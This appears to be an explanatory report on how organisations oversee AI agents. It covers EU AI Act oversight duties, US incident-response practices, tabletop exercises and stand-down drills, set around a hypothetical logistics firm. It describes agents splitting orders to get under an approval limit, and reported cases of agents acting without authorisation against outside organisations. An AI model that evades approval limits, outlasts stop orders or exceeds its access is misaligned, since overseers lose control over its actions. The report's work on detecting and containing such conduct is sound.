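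### Alerts that act

An alert can also propose a response, or the software can respond by itself. This reduces the need for quick judgement, but it may bring back automation bias. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, most of the students carried out the wrong repair that their aid proposed.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) tested AI models that supervise another agent and step in at set points. The best model improved results by 29.1 points, after accounting for the harm from unnecessary interruptions. Most of the models rarely raised false alarms, but one interfered with 8 of 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway. These interruptions did little damage in the test, but cancelling a sound order at the logistics firm could leave a warehouse empty. Because the test used only AI supervisors, it doesn't show how a person would respond to their proposals.

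Even if the software only pauses a run, the analyst still has to find the cause. The analyst could write down a likely cause before seeing the software's suggestion. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this safeguard to keep people from anchoring on an AI system's answer.

The overseer's response also needs to be clear to the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, recommends letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If an overseer refuses one split order without ruling out splitting, an ordering agent may try splitting the order differently.

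### AI assistants for reviewers

An AI assistant can help overseers by summarising an agent's long run or pointing out suspicious steps. Most of the experiments have tested such help on single AI answers, where it works well if the assistant is right. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested it on the review of court rulings against people who had not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers relied on some of the assistant's mistakes but caught most of them, and its correct advice helped them more than its mistakes hurt them.

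Results are less encouraging on cases that are difficult for the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model's help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but produced no clear gain where it was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs help.

How the assistant presents its help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judging whether sentences were factually correct relied too much on the assistant when it showed its verdict with its confidence, or with its evidence and reasoning. The study found no sign of overreliance with other presentations. An assistant at the logistics firm might therefore do better to show the analyst the supplier's confirmation and the usual order size without giving its verdict.

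Help with checking agents' work has produced smaller gains. The new interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that make people think before accepting an AI-written plan. People who had to examine the plan's assumptions judged it most accurately, but their lead was statistically clear only over people given "what if" questions, not over people given no prompt.

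### Do agents change too fast for training?

A company can replace the model behind its agents within hours, whereas a reactor's control room may stay the same for decades. Gaube and colleagues note that short release cycles make it hard to identify what overseers need to be able to do. The narrowness of what people learned in the spacecraft experiments adds to the problem, because practice with past failures may do little to prepare an analyst for new ones.

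The objection applies to some skills more than others. One update can make knowledge of an agent's normal behaviour and typical mistakes out of date. Three other skills should remain useful for much longer: comparing a report with independent records, testing a suspected cause, and knowing what keeps running after someone presses a stop button. A training course can teach those skills, while planted alerts cover whatever has changed. The firm could add each new failure to its collection within days and remove those that its agents no longer produce.

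The firm also chooses when to adopt a new version. The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability. After an update, that evidence is weaker because it comes from the previous version, so the firm should tighten its limits again until the new agent has a track record and the analysts have practised with it. If updates arrive too quickly for this, the firm can skip some, though it will then run a slightly older agent for a while.

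## What do laws and official guidance require of overseers?

Laws and official guidance leave most decisions about an overseer's training to employers. The European Union's AI Act contains binding rules on human oversight, but the main ones will not apply until December 2027. The United States and its allies have published guidance for organisations that build or use AI agents, and all of it is voluntary.

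### What the AI Act asks of builders and users

The Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or law enforcement, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. The logistics firm's ordering agents would probably fall outside both groups. An agent that allocated work among the firm's drivers or evaluated their performance would probably be high-risk.

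Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that builds the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with safeguards that suit its risks and its degree of autonomy. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies
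- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The last point requires more than a stop button. A button that left a stock transfer half finished would probably not satisfy it.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer (the organisation using the system) may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work, and many of the most likely users work in these areas.

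Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers of any high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the Act thus makes the provider responsible for the system's design and the deployer responsible for how the organisation oversees it.

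### Later dates and a weaker duty to train

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations*, lawmakers allowed more time because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus did not change what Article 14 requires.

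It did weaken the AI literacy requirement in Article 4. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI systems in an informed way and recognise their risks. The article covers every provider and deployer, so it already applies to the logistics firm if the firm operates in the EU. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to help staff develop it, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

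The Commission had first proposed removing the duty altogether, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Caroli's *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026) describes the compromise as closer to a duty to make efforts than a duty to achieve a result.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, takes a similar view. Its *AI literacy* guidance says organisations need no standard course, outside certificate or AI officer. It advises them to keep training records, because a lack of AI literacy could violate the duty of care, especially if it led to harm. The firm could probably comply by giving its analysts a course on the agents they oversee and recording who took it, even if nobody checked afterwards whether they could find a breach in a log.

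### How can anyone prove awareness?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias, and they doubt that anyone can easily enforce it. Awareness of the bias is a state of mind, and the Act does not explain how to show that an overseer has it. Providers may therefore assume that a warning in the manual fulfills their duty. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning is not enough, because the Act requires oversight to be effective. If they are right, automation bias among overseers could itself be evidence that the provider had failed to fulfill its duty.

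But that is also hard to prove. An overseer who accepts one wrong answer may have relied too much on the system or may have made a reasonable mistake. A pattern shows only over many decisions, and recreating the conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers had learned about the bias and how long they spent on each decision. If an analyst had approved 200 orders in two seconds each, the time stamps would be strong evidence of inattention.

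Sometimes people also disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose provider considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men to an interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The overseer may still judge the selection fair, since EU discrimination law does not bind the overseer to the provider's measure. A court would struggle to decide whether the overseer had relied on the tool too much.

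Article 14 of the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26(2) can plausibly be read as giving deployers a matching duty for the causes they control.

Awareness of the bias may be the wrong goal. In the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues, a warning alone did little to make students check their aid. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research, so that providers would have to use methods that reduce the bias. They also warn that overseers may overcorrect and reject good output, which would harm the deployer and the people affected.

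Even a deployer that met both articles could break the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a decision falls into this category if the automated result was decisive, even if a person had the power to choose differently. Decisions may therefore still be legally automated if the overseer always follows the system.

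### Testing by checklist or by experiment

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test whether oversight complies with the Act. One is a checklist that would turn Article 14 into simple items, such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. A checklist takes little effort, but an organisation could tick every item while its overseers missed most errors.

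An experiment would measure whether overseers monitoring the system for a set time noticed bad outputs and intervened when they should. This would test the oversight itself, but it requires specialists and may take several studies. The results may not apply in another workplace, and it is unclear whether an organisation should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff.

Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results are unclear. But oversight that does not work can still get a clear pass on a checklist. The logistics firm could satisfy every item even if 37% of planted flaws got past its monitor and analysts.

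An experiment with planted breaches might take fewer resources. Planting 18 a day could expose a serious weakness in the firm's analysts as a group within about a week. Somebody would still have to decide what detection rate is good enough, though, and the Act doesn't specify one.

Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible. The uncertainty may be hardest on small businesses that can't afford a compliance department.

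### Ten practices from three US agencies

US guidance deals more directly with agents that go wrong. NIST (which develops US technical standards), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA (the federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* on 16 October 2026, after the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. "Super intelligence" here means AI. ExecutiveGov reports that a recent executive order directs US agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

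The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It defines a control incident as a significant breach, by agents acting without instruction, of the limits on their task or its oversight. Those limits can be implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. If the logistics firm's agents split an order to avoid needing a manager's approval, that could be a control incident even if no written rule banned splitting orders and the supplier cancelled them all free of charge.

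A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, the firm might discover that its agents could have used their login to raise their own spending limit, although none had tried.

The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, for instance by hiding commands in a web page that the agent read. An analyst looking at a strange order may not know whether an attacker was involved. In the first minutes this matters little, because a pause makes sense either way, but an attacker's involvement affects how the firm investigates and reports the event.

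The ten practices follow the course of an incident:

| Stage | Practices | Examples of the work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Limit what agents can reach, define incidents and their severity, run drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring<br>4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Set each agent's boundaries, attack the monitors to find their weaknesses |
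| Respond | 5. Evidence<br>6. Shutdown | Keep logs, stop the affected runs, pause and investigate similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Containment before restarting | Check that the new safeguards would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Affected parties<br>9. Government<br>10. The public | Warn every organisation whose systems the agents exploited |

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, an organisation should start or resume a training run, test or deployment only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. This makes clear who decides, but it is as hard for an outsider to check whether leaders are "satisfied" as it is to check whether OpenAI was "confident", the condition it set for resuming training.

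The recommendation is for staff to take part in drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting, but it does not set how often they should do so or what counts as a pass. A summary in the National Law Review adds that people should verify the key facts of an investigation, with a cross-check by AI models from a different family. This is sensible because Anthropic found that a monitor could accept a model's mistaken reasoning that the model's environment was not real.

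Some of the advice on recovery is specific to AI. If an incident happens during training, staff should restart without reinforcing the misconduct or making it harder to detect next time. They should also document the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

The National Law Review predicts that the voluntary practices will become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and used its agents reasonably. If so, a company that ignored them could find its conduct harder to defend in court.

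### Do the practices overlook deployers and victims?

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga argues that the main audience for NIST's guidance is organisations that train or test agents, which leaves out the victims. By the executive's count, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time.

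The executive also objects that the practices' list of what to monitor omits the accounts, permissions and access keys a deployed agent uses. A company that uses someone else's agent often cannot see its trajectory, so the company's own access records may be its best evidence. Companies typically keep such records for 90 days. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Services Australia, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. By then, a victim might have deleted the records.

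The complaint is fair about deployers, who get little more than a remark that the practices may also apply to them, but it is less fair about victims. The practices for AI developers include opening channels for outsiders to report incidents and warning organisations whose systems an agent used to reach another target. A warning helps less if the victim has no records left to examine, so the logistics firm should keep its logs for longer than 90 days. It should also include a duty to notify in its contracts with AI suppliers.

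NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters the agency still has to clarify. NIST also plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, but MeriTalk reports that it has set no deadlines.

### Advice for organisations that use agents

In May 2026, six national cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The guidance covers risks from agents' privileges, design, behaviour and structure, and from unclear accountability (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*). It advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, according to a passage that TinyFish quotes.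 TechInformed reports that it also advises them to begin with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information.

The guidance also gives overseers specific controls. S2i2's *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own* lists live monitoring, compulsory approval for steps that involve a decision, auditable records, and reversible actions. An agent approved for low-risk work should not be able to move to riskier work by itself. At the logistics firm, an agent that reroutes lorries would need a person's permission before it started buying stock.

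Compulsory approval is the least reassuring of these controls, because few developers in Anthropic's test refused a plainly dangerous command. Overseeing reversible actions is less demanding, because an overseer who misses a mistake at first may still be able to undo it.

### Which skills are left to the employer?

Article 14 is the most specific about skills. It covers understanding the system, detecting anomalies, interpreting output, and using override and stop controls. It also covers awareness of automation bias, which is part of trusting a system as much as the evidence warrants. The US practices add diagnosis and escalation, but mostly as tasks for an organisation rather than abilities a particular person must have.

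The main omission in the laws and guidance is judgement under time pressure. Article 14 requires a means of stopping the system and the US practices call for shutdown policies, but neither explains how to weigh a doubtful alert against the consequences of a shutdown. The US agencies ask organisations to score the severity of incidents, but list severity scores among the areas for future work.

Employers also have to decide how good an overseer must be. Article 26(2) requires "necessary" competence without defining it, and Article 4 sets no particular level of AI literacy. Neither the Act's oversight articles nor the US practices specify how much an overseer should know about the agent's task, how many agents one person may watch, or what share of planted failures an overseer should catch. The US licensing rules for reactor operators are far more specific.

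The overseer's motives are the employer's concern too. A planner whose bonus depends on on-time deliveries could have all the competence, training and authority that Article 26(2) requires and still have a reason not to stop the agents.

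## How does a tabletop exercise test readiness, and how far can it be trusted?

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which staff talk through their response to an invented incident. A facilitator describes the situation, the staff explain what they would do, and the facilitator gives them more information, called injects, at planned times. Nobody touches a real system, so a firm can find out whether its staff agree on who may stop its AI agents while the agents keep running.

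Emergency planners used tabletop exercises long before AI agents existed. In the United States they follow a common doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency maintains. NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) sets out a similar method for computer emergencies.

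### Choosing a decision and an objective

Planners should start from the decision they want to test. Hurley reports in IT Brew that Howard Foard, of the technology company Booz Allen, first asks clients why they want a tabletop exercise. Another practitioner told Hurley that many people run one because they have heard it is a good idea, and end up with no measurable result.

A tabletop exercise needs only one main aim. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, reviewed 15 studies and found that most of the exercises had several aims, although these can conflict. For example, a facilitator should help players who get stuck if the exercise is meant to teach, but that help distorts the result if the aim is to measure how well they perform.

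Past failures are a good source of aims for an exercise. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, drew lessons from 31 exercises with US health departments. One lesson, according to Chambers and colleagues, was to build exercises around problems that earlier ones had exposed, such as unclear roles, rather than around a type of disaster. The logistics firm might test the decision of whether to suspend the ordering agents when several seem to be evading the approval limit.

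The planners then turn the aim into objectives that the players can visibly meet or miss. An objective such as "improve awareness of AI risk" would not work, because nobody could fail it. Under HSEEP, an objective should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. The doctrine's example requires city staff to send a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of hearing about it. The firm's main objective could be that the incident lead declares an incident or rules one out, and gives a reason, within 15 minutes of learning that a problem affects more than one warehouse.

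### Writing the scenario and the injects

The firm writes the scenario after setting the objectives. Grance and colleagues recommend keeping it short, because players tend to pick a long one apart instead of responding to it. Several of the studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed favour detailed, realistic scenarios. The firm can satisfy both by describing the situation in three sentences and using real details, such as its suppliers' names and a copy of the screen its analysts use.

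For each inject, the planners write down when it arrives, who sends and receives it, how it is sent, and its exact wording. They also note the response they expect and the objective the inject serves. HSEEP allows for contingency injects, which the exercise staff use only if the players miss an expected step. For example, if the analyst never calls the incident lead, a warehouse manager can phone the lead to ask why deliveries have stopped. Without the manager's call, the exercise would end before it reached the decision it was meant to test.

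The first injects should leave the cause unclear. In an exercise about rogue AI agents, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, players favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. If players learned from the opening message that the agents were evading a limit, they would no longer have to work out the cause, which is their hardest judgement.

### Players, facilitator and evaluators

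The players are the people who would have to respond in a real incident. At the firm, they are an on-call analyst, a planner, the incident lead, an executive and an engineer who controls the agents' credentials. Grance and colleagues advise exercising senior and operational staff separately at first, then together to test how they coordinate. The firm's exercise brings both groups together, so each should already have had some practice.

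Seniority can distort the result. Dausey and colleagues noticed that some people are less comfortable making mistakes in front of certain coworkers. An analyst sitting beside an executive may wait for the executive to speak, which would hide whether the analyst alone would have paused the agents. The firm could put the executive in another room and have the players phone when they want a decision.

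A facilitator runs the discussion and at least one evaluator records it. According to a CISA handbook (2020), the evaluator should take detailed notes and not prompt the players. The facilitator needs similar restraint. Grance and colleagues tell facilitators to keep asking questions until the discussion has met all the objectives, which is sensible for training but would let every team pass a test. When the firm is measuring performance, the evaluator should write down every hint the facilitator gives.

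### A 90-minute exercise for the logistics firm

Ninety minutes is short for a tabletop exercise. Grance and colleagues say two to eight hours is typical, and *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* describes a tabletop that needed more than two. The firm can manage with less because it has five players and one main decision, but they won't have time to discuss the law or draft a public statement.

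The facilitator spends five minutes on the rules and the scenario: "It is a hot Thursday in July. The ordering agents have been running on new instructions since Monday. You are at your usual posts." Play lasts 65 minutes and the discussion afterwards takes 20.

| Minute | Time in the story | Inject | Response the planners expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14:00 | The monitor alerts the analyst to six orders for bottled water from one supplier, each between $4,600 and $4,900. Orders above $5,000 need a manager's approval. | Read the runs and look for an approval |
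| 17 | 14:12 | A colleague tells the analyst that agents serving two other warehouses are placing similar orders. | Pause all the ordering agents for half an hour and call the incident lead |
| 30 | 14:25 | The supplier phones to say that loading starts at 15:00, and asks whether the firm still wants the water. | Ask the supplier to wait, and decide whether to extend the pause |
| 45 | 16:00 | An engineer offers to reset the agents, which would erase their logs. | Copy the logs first |
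| 60 | 08:00 on Friday | The sales director reports that two warehouses are almost empty and wants every agent running by 09:00. | Ask what caused the orders and what has changed, then decide |

For the first 45 minutes, the exercise runs in real time so the evaluator can time the players' decisions. After that, the story jumps ahead, because nobody would learn anything by waiting for Friday morning.

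Players receive evidence only if they ask for it. The facilitator holds cards showing the agents' logs, the supplier's confirmation and the record of approvals. *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise* (Sena, Forde and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar use of index cards in an exercise for hospital doctors. One card described each casualty, and another described what the doctors would find if they examined the patient again. Cards like these let the evaluator see which evidence players think to look for, which is part of the skill of diagnosis.

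In the version with a real breach, the log card shows that an agent first tried to place one order for $28,500, then split it into six orders after the software rejected it for lack of approval.

### A version in which the alert is false

Like the firm's training, its exercises should include false alarms so that they don't reward stopping every time. The second version has the same five injects but a different card. This time, the approval record shows that a manager approved the water for all three warehouses on Monday and asked for small deliveries because some loading bays were under repair.

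Under the stopping rule, a short pause is reasonable in both versions, since the analyst can't yet tell them apart. In the version that is a false alarm, the pause costs about $1,000 if the team finds the approval and releases the agents within half an hour, but $50,000 if it keeps them stopped for a day without looking for the approval.

The last inject needs an alternative for players who have already released the agents. The sales director then has no reason to demand a restart, and instead asks them to switch off the alert that caused the trouble. This tests whether one false alarm would make them give up a useful warning.

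Players should know that some exercises contain no breach, but not which ones. The firm could toss a coin to decide whether each exercise contains one. It shouldn't copy the real proportion, because only 2.2% of its monitor's alerts are real and it would have to run about 45 exercises for each breach. But an even split makes breaches more than 20 times as common in exercises as they are among real alerts. So the exercise can show how players handle a suspicious alert, but a good result doesn't mean they would take the two-hundredth alert of the day as seriously.

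A single exercise is also weak evidence of a team's readiness. A team that chose at random between stopping and continuing would be right half the time in one version, and would be right in both versions a quarter of the time. The firm should change the goods and the cards before running the second version with the same people, because they would otherwise go straight to the approval record.

### The scoring sheet

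The planners write the sheet before the exercise, so that the evaluator knows what to record and nobody can adjust the standard to fit the result. The firm's sheet has five measures:

| Measure | Good result if the breach is real | Good result if the alert is false |
|---|---|---|
| Time to declare an incident | The incident lead declares one by minute 32 | The incident lead rules one out by minute 32, or declares one and withdraws it when the approval turns up |
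| Who authorised the stop | The analyst pauses the agents and the incident lead extends the pause | The analyst pauses the agents and the incident lead ends the pause |
| Evidence preserved | Players copy the logs before any reset | Players keep the logs and the approval record |
| Whom the players told | The supplier before 15:00, then the executive and the planners | The supplier, to confirm the order, and the planners |
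| Whether the restart was justified | Players know the cause and have tested a fix, or restart only work that the fault can't affect | The approval accounts for all the suspicious orders |

A team gets two marks for doing something unprompted and on time, one for doing it late or after a hint, and none for not doing it. The firm shouldn't add the marks up, because a total of eight out of ten could mean two small delays, or that the team did everything else well but erased the only record of what the agents had done.

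The second measure is needed because people often haven't settled the question in advance. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2025) reports that an Amazon Web Services response team sees customers improvise when they have to contain an AI system. The customers sometimes do more damage than the attacker because nobody has worked out which parts of the business depend on the system. Saul recommends deciding beforehand what losses each way of stopping a system would cause and who has the authority to accept them. The evaluator should therefore record who gave the order and whether anyone else in the room believed the decision was theirs.

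Scoring the decision to restart the agents takes the most discretion, so two evaluators should score it separately and compare notes. They should judge it on the evidence the players had asked for by the time they decided. A team that restarted the agents without looking at the logs made a poor decision even if the alert was false.

The marks can also do harm if managers use them to judge individuals, because players will then choose whatever is easiest to defend, which in an exercise is usually to stop everything. Under HSEEP, facilitators remind tabletop players that they are making decisions in a no-fault environment. The firm should treat a low mark as a fault in its own arrangements until it has evidence of another cause.

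### Finding the cause and testing again

As soon as play ends, the facilitator asks the players what went well, where they need more training and what the firm should change in its plan. Chambers and colleagues report that some organisations hold a second discussion a few weeks later, when people have had time to reflect.

The evaluators then write an after-action report. They reconstruct what happened, compare it with what the plan required, and look for the root cause of each difference. Suppose the analyst decided to call the incident lead at minute 19 but reached them only at minute 34, so the firm missed its main objective. The analyst had dialled an old number because the rota was out of date. The root cause is that nobody was responsible for updating it, so telling analysts to escalate faster would not fix the problem.

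Each correction needs an owner and a deadline. In this case, the head of operations might take charge of the rota by the end of the month and check it every Monday. The firm should keep the correction on a list until someone shows that it works, for instance by ringing the number on the rota one evening.

Organisations often neglect this last stage. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) cites research on health services where the same lessons kept emerging from exercises and real incidents, a sign that nobody had acted on them. An exercise that reveals a fault nobody then fixes may be worse than no exercise, because the firm now has a report that makes it look prepared.

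### Do exercises improve performance or only confidence?

People who take part in exercises usually feel better prepared afterwards. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, an evaluation of pandemic exercises, reports that more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future emergency. Much of the evidence is self-reported like this, partly because asking people how they feel is cheap and quick.

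Sena and colleagues measured knowledge as well as confidence. They ran a one-hour tabletop exercise on a mass-casualty disaster for 18 doctors training in emergency medicine, with short lectures before and after. The doctors' typical confidence in handling such a disaster rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale. Their scores on questions about disaster medicine went from 63% to 64%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet everyone who answered the second survey agreed that the exercise was an effective way to teach.

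The doctors may still have learned something. Only 13 of them answered the second survey, while the first also included doctors who didn't attend. The test had eight questions on medical knowledge, but Sena and colleagues cared more about how the group organised itself. Still, the confidence scores alone would have made the exercise look like a clear success.

Confidence can also fade. *Preparing clinicians for practice* reviewed 23 articles on simulated on-call shifts for medical students and new doctors, which are more hands-on than a tabletop. All 23 reported greater confidence straight after the simulation. One followed its participants for six months and found them less confident than just after the simulation, although they had been working as doctors since. They may have become less capable, or they may have learned what the job is really like and begun to judge their own abilities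 more accurately.

A real emergency is the most demanding test. Skryabina and colleagues studied health staff who responded to the Manchester Arena bombing of 22 May 2017, which killed 22 people. Two months earlier, the region had rehearsed for mass casualties in a one-day tabletop exercise for 108 people and a live exercise in which ambulance services and hospitals practised distributing casualties in real time. Both exercises used a new plan for sharing patients among hospitals.

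Staff who had attended an exercise felt better prepared for the bombing than those who had not. In interviews, they described following a plan they had recently practised and helping colleagues who had missed the exercises. Skryabina and colleagues call this strong objective evidence that the exercises improved the response. It is encouraging and unusually close to real conditions, but "objective" is too strong because the main measures were the staff's own views of their training, roles and performance. Only 86 people answered the survey, 79 of them about Manchester. Most of those at the tabletop were commanders, who may have felt better prepared anyway. The effect of the tabletop also cannot be separated from that of the live exercise a week later.

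The wider research has similar weaknesses. Chambers and colleagues reviewed 15 studies and found that only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria. They also describe the effect of exercises on real emergencies as an underdeveloped area of research.

They and Skryabina and colleagues both point to a model by Kirkpatrick that separates four results of training: whether people liked it, whether they learned anything, whether they behave differently afterwards and whether outcomes improve. Most of the evidence above concerns the first result, or people's own impressions of the other three. The firm's scoring sheet provides better evidence because it records what players decided, though only in an invented incident. To find out whether the scores predict how a team will perform, the firm would have to compare them with the same team's results in a live drill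 or a real event.

A more modest reason to trust tabletop exercises is that they can reveal faults, whether or not they improve anyone's skills. If an exercise shows that two people each thought the other could authorise a stop, the firm has found a real fault in its arrangements and doesn't need a survey to confirm it. A good result is harder to interpret, because it shows only that one team handled one scenario that the planners had thought of.

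### What a discussion can and cannot test

Tabletop exercises are well suited to testing authority and communication because in real incidents, too, people use both largely by talking. A player who can't say during an exercise who may extend a pause won't know in a real incident either. In OpenAI's September incident, staff were unsure whether a run should have stopped. An hour's discussion could have exposed that sort of confusion.

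A tabletop also tests judgement fairly well. Players have to weigh a doubtful alert against the harm a stop would do, and give reasons that the evaluator can examine. However, they are under less pressure than in a real incident, because stopping the agents in an exercise won't lose any customers. The false version and the sales director's demands restore some of that pressure.

A tabletop exercise doesn't test sustained attention, because it leaves out the long, uneventful watch that wears attention down. Players know that something is about to happen, have no other work and spend an hour with colleagues. The analyst also receives the suspicious orders in the first inject, so the exercise can't show whether the analyst would have picked them out from 200 other alerts.

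Technical skill is just as hard to test by talking. A player can say "I'd revoke the agents' credentials" and the facilitator moves on, but in a real incident the analyst might lack permission or miss one of the accounts. SANS, a security training company, asks organisations how long it would take to replace every credential, and when they last did so "for real rather than on paper". Saul recommends having analysts actually retrieve the records they would need, because they can't retrieve logs that nobody collected before an incident.

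For the same reason, the times on the scoring sheet are shorter than they would be in a real incident. The players are already together and awake. OpenAI needed hours to begin stopping its runs in July, but in a tabletop, that step takes only as long as saying it.

### Live drills and the stand-down drill

In a live drill, staff carry out the response on real systems or copies of them. According to HSEEP, a discussion may be enough to review a plan, but finding out whether people can carry it out may require an exercise with real actions. Skryabina and colleagues cite studies in which practice under pressure exposed errors that neither discussion nor normal work had revealed. Drills also cost more than discussions and can cause damage, so most organisations start with a discussion.

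Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, a short opinion article, proposes a stand-down drill for AI agents. The organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and are no longer doing anything. The article argues that the organisation must test the agents while they are working together, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face achieved far more as a group than tests of single agents would have suggested.

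The drill checks access because an agent's agreement to stop is worth little if its tools still work. The logistics firm could run it as follows:

1. Engineers start 50 ordering and routing agents on a copy of the firm's systems, with fictional suppliers, and let them work together for an hour.
2. The analyst gives the order to stop, using the same controls as in a real incident.
3. Engineers try each agent's credentials and confirm that every one of them fails.
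4. For the next hour, they watch for new orders, messages and network connections, including any from programs that the agents had started earlier.
5. They check the stock records for transfers that the stop left half finished.

The last step matters because Saul warns that killing an agent can corrupt the data that other systems rely on.

A single successful drill is limited evidence that agents will stop when ordered. Even if all 50 agents stopped, the overall failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. About 300 agents would have to stop without a failure to bring that figure below 1%. These figures assume that agents fail independently, but agents that share software would probably fail together, perhaps under conditions that the drill didn't include. The article proposes denying agents any access until an organisation is sure that they will obey an order to stop. No drill can provide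 that certainty, though one failure is enough to show that the controls don't work.

The stand-down drill is a proposal, and the article reports no trials of it. It tests the controls more than the people, since the analyst knows in advance that stopping is the right answer. The tabletop exercise tests the decision whether to stop, so the two complement each other.

### Unannounced tests

Staff who know an exercise is coming will read the plan and charge their phones beforehand. An unannounced test shows how they respond on an ordinary day. SANS suggests asking whether anyone would be paged within the hour if something happened on a Saturday, and the most convincing way to find out is to run an unannounced test on a Saturday.

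The logistics firm could send a realistic alert to the on-call analyst at an unexpected hour, then record when the analyst opens it, what evidence they check and when the incident lead answers the phone. Unlike a tabletop exercise, this test includes real delays. It can also show whether a tired analyst notices the alert among all the others, just as the planted breaches described earlier test everyday detection.

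Under HSEEP, exercise messages should be clearly labeled so that nobody mistakes them for real ones, but an unannounced alert can't be. An analyst who believes the alert is real may stop the real agents or phone a supplier. The firm should tell one or two people about the test and have them watch it throughout, reveal it before anyone acts on a live system, and call it off at once if a real incident begins. If tests are too frequent, analysts may assume that any strange alert is another test, which would make a real breach more dangerous.

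Because of these limits, an unannounced test usually covers only the first part of a response. It can show whether the right people wake up and reach one another within 20 minutes, but not how they would handle the sales director the next morning.

Hospitals in England already combine several methods. According to Skryabina and colleagues, the health service required them to hold a communication exercise at least every six months, a tabletop every year, and both a command-post exercise and a major live exercise every three years. The firm could adopt the first two intervals, with the communication exercise unannounced. Three years is too long between live drills, because the firm will have replaced its agents several times by then. It should repeat the stand-down drill whenever it changes the agents' model, permissions or stop controls.

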